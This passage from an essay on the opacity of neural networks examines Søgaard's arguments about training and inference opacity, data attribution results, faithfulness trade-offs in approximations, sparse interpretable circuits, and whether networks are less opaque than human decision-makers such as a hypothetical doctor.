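| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning, 1% of data removed | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters, 100-step stretches | 0.86 to 0.99 |
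| Lee and colleagues | 86 million parameters, full run | 0.17 to 0.22 |

The rows show that a stored history can be very useful, although they are not directly comparable because the teams removed different amounts of data. On the image classifier, earlier methods reached only about 0.25.

They also show that a stored history is not enough. Deng and colleagues could easily account for the order of the data by replaying the log. After they also matched their formula to the training algorithm, the remaining errors came mostly from treating the effects of removing an example as simple and proportional. These errors grew when each update was larger and when more training followed the removed example. In the full run that Lee and colleagues studied, the quantity they tracked grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this multiplies it by more than 10^52, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite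 or undefined. Limiting the growth removed the infinite and undefined scores but did not fix the predictions.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method has other drawbacks. Explaining each prediction takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. The method also fails when small changes to the data have erratic effects. A workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but this leaves out the earliest data. If Kwok and colleagues' results carry over, small changes matter most in that early part of training.

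All of these models are small by current standards. For large language models, finding the most influential training data is still "a fundamental open problem", according to Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*.

### Can anyone summarize a training history?

Søgaard expects training-opacity to be harder to reduce than inference-opacity, partly because there is much more to summarize. He estimates that training a network with n parameters on m batches involves at least m × n² interactions, which he describes as parameter updates. But if each batch updates each parameter once, there are only m × n updates. The larger figure would make more sense as a count of how each parameter affects every other parameter's update. For the 86-million-parameter model, m × n is about 2.6 trillion and m × n² is about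 2 × 10^20, and nobody could read a history of either length.

He suggests skipping the individual steps and learning to predict the final parameters from a few characteristics of the dataset, such as its size or how common each class is. With d characteristics, this would reduce the problem to d × n numbers, or 4.3 billion for the same model if d is 50. He grants that this ignores how training unfolded, and that n alone may be too many numbers to understand.

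A more basic problem is that the proposal leaves out the order of the data, which Søgaard blames for training-opacity. The perceptron runs that ended at (1, 0) and (1, 1) used the same dataset, so no formula based only on the dataset's characteristics could predict both results. Adding the order and the starting weights to the list would fix this, but the list would no longer be short.

He also suggests predicting something coarser, such as a model's accuracy, and accepts that this may lose a lot of information. The arithmetic experiments give some reason to think this could work. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the ranking of individual blocks of text by influence changed almost completely, but the kinds of data with the strongest effects stayed the same. When they continued training a partly trained model without worked examples,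 it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Part of this effect may come from the format, since the worked examples looked like the test problems. Still, "it needed the worked examples" is a short and useful answer to how the model learned arithmetic, though it doesn't explain any single parameter's value.

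## How far can opacity be reduced, and are people any less opaque?

Søgaard thinks that making a network linear or discrete, for example by binarizing it, will not make its predictions transparent. Either change may help people understand the network, but if predictions are hard to explain because of the network's size, a linear or discrete model with a billion parameters is still too big to follow.

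This slightly understates how much linearity helps, because even a huge linear network reduces to a few numbers if it has few inputs and outputs. But a linear replacement often behaves differently from the original network.

Pruning reduces a network's size directly by removing parameters. Researchers can remove 19 of every 20 from some networks with only a small drop in performance, but this still leaves 50,000 parameters out of a million, or 5 billion out of 100 billion. The pruned network may also behave differently from the original. If each gets 95% of cases right, they could disagree on as many as 10%, because they may get different cases wrong.

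A *saliency map* simplifies much more. It scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a prediction, and might highlight the pixels that led a network to report a tumor. Søgaard treats these maps as very small linear models. People can understand one at a glance, but he cites research suggesting that existing methods are unreliable. He is more hopeful about *uptraining*, or training a small model to imitate a large one. He takes it as proof of concept that much smaller models can often summarize the behavior of very large ones.

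### The abstractiveness–faithfulness trade-off

Søgaard compares these simplifications to summaries of a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out a lot, and a half-page summary even more. Research on summarization has found that summaries that abstract more from the details contain more sentences that the original does not support. Similarly, a simpler explanation of a network tends to match it less exactly.

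He turns this into a minimization problem. The best approximation of a network is the one with the lowest value of

Σ ℓ(yᵃᵢ, yᵒᵢ) + λ‖θᵃ‖₀

Here yᵒᵢ is the original network's output for input i, yᵃᵢ is the approximation's output for the same input, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The sum runs over all the inputs the researcher tests. ‖θᵃ‖₀ is the number of nonzero parameters in the approximation, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

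Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has three approximations of one network. The first has 10 parameters and a total discrepancy of 20, the second has 1,000 parameters and a total discrepancy of 5, and the third has 50,000 parameters and a total discrepancy of 1. All the parameters are nonzero.

| λ | Total for 10 parameters | Total for 1,000 parameters | Total for 50,000 parameters | Best choice |
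|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 105 | 5,001 | 10 parameters |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 15 | 501 | 1,000 parameters |
| 0.00005 | 20.0005 | 5.05 | 3.5 | 50,000 parameters |

The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but researchers still have to choose λ. Schuster and Boge, who adopt the trade-off from Søgaard, think the right balance depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs a more faithful explanation, while a user deciding whether to trust a prediction would generally prefer a simpler one. That preference is risky because users are usually the least able to notice that an explanation is wrong.

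The best choice also depends on how many inputs the researcher tests, because the formula adds up the discrepancies instead of averaging them. With λ = 0.02, the totals are 20.2, 25 and 1,001, so the smallest approximation has the lowest total. If the researcher tests twice as many inputs and the sum of the discrepancies doubles, the totals become 40.2, 30 and 1,002, and the 1,000-parameter approximation has the lowest total. Averaging the discrepancies would remove this dependence on the number of inputs.

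The formula also counts the size of the approximation, not that of the original network. This fits awkwardly with Søgaard's claim about size, because opacity then depends on how small a faithful approximation can be.

### Matching outputs without matching reasons

Søgaard hopes that learning theory can provide "provable guarantees for transparency". It can provide some guarantees about outputs. If an approximation agrees with a network on 3,000 new, randomly chosen inputs, a researcher can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs from the same source. Such guarantees don't cover inputs from other sources, so an approximation that works on one hospital's scans might fail on scans from another hospital's machines.

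Even perfect agreement would not show that two models produce their outputs for the same reasons. The philosopher Uwe Peters gives the example of a system that relies on ethnicity to predict whether released prisoners will reoffend. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, a second model can predict the system's outputs fairly well from age. Someone who used this second model as an explanation would wrongly attribute the predictions to age and miss the discrimination.

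In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to the objection that approximations like this offer only rationalizations. He argues that scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that misrepresent their subject, so an approximation can provide real understanding of a network without matching it perfectly or working in a similar way. This is a good answer to a blanket rejection of approximations. A physicist who ignores air resistance when calculating how a stone falls still gets the main cause right. But the model based on age misidentifies the main cause, and comparing outputs may not reveal the error.

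Researchers usually have no known correct explanation to check a method's output against, which Schuster and Boge call the ground-truth problem. They propose consistency tests as a partial substitute. Each explanation method should give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for clearly different ones. Methods that pass this test and aim to explain the same thing should then agree about a particular case.

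Popular methods of explaining networks often fail. In one study that Schuster and Boge cite, most kinds of saliency map looked very similar for trained networks and for untrained networks with random weights, so they can hardly have shown what the trained networks had learned. In other studies, LIME and SHAP, two common methods for scoring the importance of features, rarely agreed.

Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. Several methods might all give age as the explanation in Peters's example if they learned from the same records. These tests therefore provide a strong reason to distrust an explanation that fails them but only a weak reason to believe one that passes.

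### How small can a faithful explanation be?

Researchers can get better evidence by changing part of a network and seeing what happens. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do the task well with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code about as well.

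One circuit, with just 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later part of the network uses this to produce the matching mark. Across the tasks, disabling the circuits severely reduced performance, which suggests that the networks rely on them.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new kind of failure is much better evidence for an explanation than matching the network's behavior on familiar inputs.

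Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections, which is Søgaard's trade-off in practice. But each circuit explains only one narrow task, whereas his definition concerns why a network gives its outputs in general. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team does not expect the method to fully explain the most advanced models.

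*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines what individual weights do across all of the training data, not just on single tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models follow an understandable pattern in when they affect the output. This is closer to what Søgaard asks for, but knowing when each weight matters does not explain how they all work together.

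Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, started with ordinary networks instead. They replaced each table of weights with two tables that contain many zeros and give nearly the same results when multiplied together. Their method minimizes the error under a limit on the number of nonzero entries, so it is close to Søgaard's formula. They applied it to all 48 main weight tables in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The replacement had 26.77 million nonzero weights, about a third of the original number.

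Further training lowered the replacement's prediction error from 3.90 to 3.44. But this training rewarded predicting text well, not imitating GPT-2, so the improvement does not show that the replacement became more faithful. A replacement can also be faithful in more than one way. When the team tested a single table of weights at high sparsity, one version stayed closer to the original weights, while another better preserved the network's performance. Søgaard's formula compares only outputs, not weights.

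Explanations that people can read in full therefore still cover only narrow tasks, while this replacement for a whole network has millions of weights.

### Mary and the bushy eyebrows

Søgaard thinks the opacity of neural networks matters in practice only if there is a transparent alternative, and when a network takes over a job, the alternative is often a person.

Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea, a disorder that disrupts breathing during sleep, have all had bushy eyebrows by an unlikely coincidence. Eric comes to her because his breathing is shallow and infrequent at night, and he has bushy eyebrows too. Mary diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric noticed that she kept looking at his eyebrows, so he complains to the National Board of Health. How could the board find out whether his eyebrows influenced her diagnosis?

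Asking Mary may not help, because people's reports of their own reasons can be unreliable. She may be unaware of her bias, and she may have forgotten the patients who gave it to her. Søgaard contrasts this with a network, whose computations are all explicit and could in theory be printed out. Both a network's computations and a person's are too complex to follow, but a person's are also inaccessible without technology that reads brains. A network's training history is also much easier to record than a person's life. He concludes that networks seem less opaque than people in practice.

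But a printout that nobody can follow does not make a network less inference-opaque under Søgaard's definition. He similarly thinks that explaining a brain in terms of billions of neurons would not be useful. So the printout shows that networks are more accessible than people, but not that they are less opaque.

Access does make experiments easier. If Mary were a network, the board could change only the eyebrows in Eric's record and run her again. If the diagnosis changed, the eyebrows would have made the difference. The board could do the same for thousands of other patients. It could show the real Mary pairs of invented patients who differ only in their eyebrows, but she might guess the purpose, and nobody could return her to her state before she met Eric. This ease of experiment seems a better argument for Søgaard's conclusion than the printout.

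Simpler models, such as decision trees, are also an alternative to deep networks, though. Fleisher describes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that they are about as accurate for many uses. Where this is true, a network's opacity matters even if every doctor is more opaque than the network.

### Should people and networks meet the same standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics often demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Judges give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons can conceal motives that the judges themselves are barely aware of. Nobody expects a judge to describe what happened in their brain. They conclude that an algorithm's explanation should resemble the reasons people give. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for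 the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. They allow an exception if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They see no such exception for transparency, partly because they know of nobody who has argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Søgaard has since argued for something very close to that claim. If he is right, their own reasoning gives regulators some reason to expect more transparency from networks than from people.

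Peters argued in 2023 that human and AI decisions are not equally opaque, because giving a reason can change what a person does next. If Mary tells Eric that she diagnosed him because of his breathing, she commits herself to judging other patients the same way, and her colleagues can criticize her if she doesn't. Her stated reason may become a good guide to her later decisions, even if it didn't accurately explain her diagnosis of Eric. By contrast, a separate model that explains a network's outputs has no effect on the network.

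Peters supports this with experiments on "choice blindness". Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to justify their choice. Most gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. When participants chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended, though some philosophers take the mistaken justifications as evidence that people are as opaque as networks.

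Mary's commitment to treat future patients consistently does not help Eric much, because he wants to know why she made her diagnosis and the commitment doesn't tell him. Peters accepts that people cannot change the cause of a past decision, and claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI. Søgaard could accept that claim and still be right about most cases. Peters's contrast may also be weaker for chatbots, because any reason a chatbot gives becomes part of the text it works from in the rest of the conversation.

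### What follows for trust

Søgaard says little about trust, but he notes that people may be preferable to networks for other reasons, such as more robust performance, a different legal status, or the dignity of dealing with a human doctor.

Being less opaque does not make a decision-maker reliable. The rule "diagnose sleep apnea in anyone with bushy eyebrows" is completely transparent but a terrible way to diagnose patients, and an opaque network could do much better.

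Two equally opaque decision-makers can also pose different risks. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill points out that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable and similar from person to person. AI systems vary much more in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency even if it is as transparent as people. How much higher that standard should be probably depends on the system. Developers can test a network on far more cases than any doctor will see, but only on the kinds of cases they think to include.

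*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that when a person has to work with an accurate but opaque system, the final decisions can be worse. For example, a doctor who sees only a network's diagnosis can't tell whether it took account of a symptom she has noticed, so she may not know when to overrule it.

Accountability is a separate problem, because nobody can fine or dismiss an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines don't need such incentives, since they have no bad motives to resist. But the companies and hospitals that use them can have bad motives, and someone still has to answer complaints and correct mistakes.

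*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that institutions that cannot explain each decision can still publish the principles a system follows, send people short letters with reasons for important decisions, and give them a predictable way to get a second look. A second look could help Eric, because another doctor could test him for sleep apnea by measuring his breathing overnight, without knowing what influenced Mary. But if she has been missing the disorder in patients with thin eyebrows, someone still needs to discover her bias.
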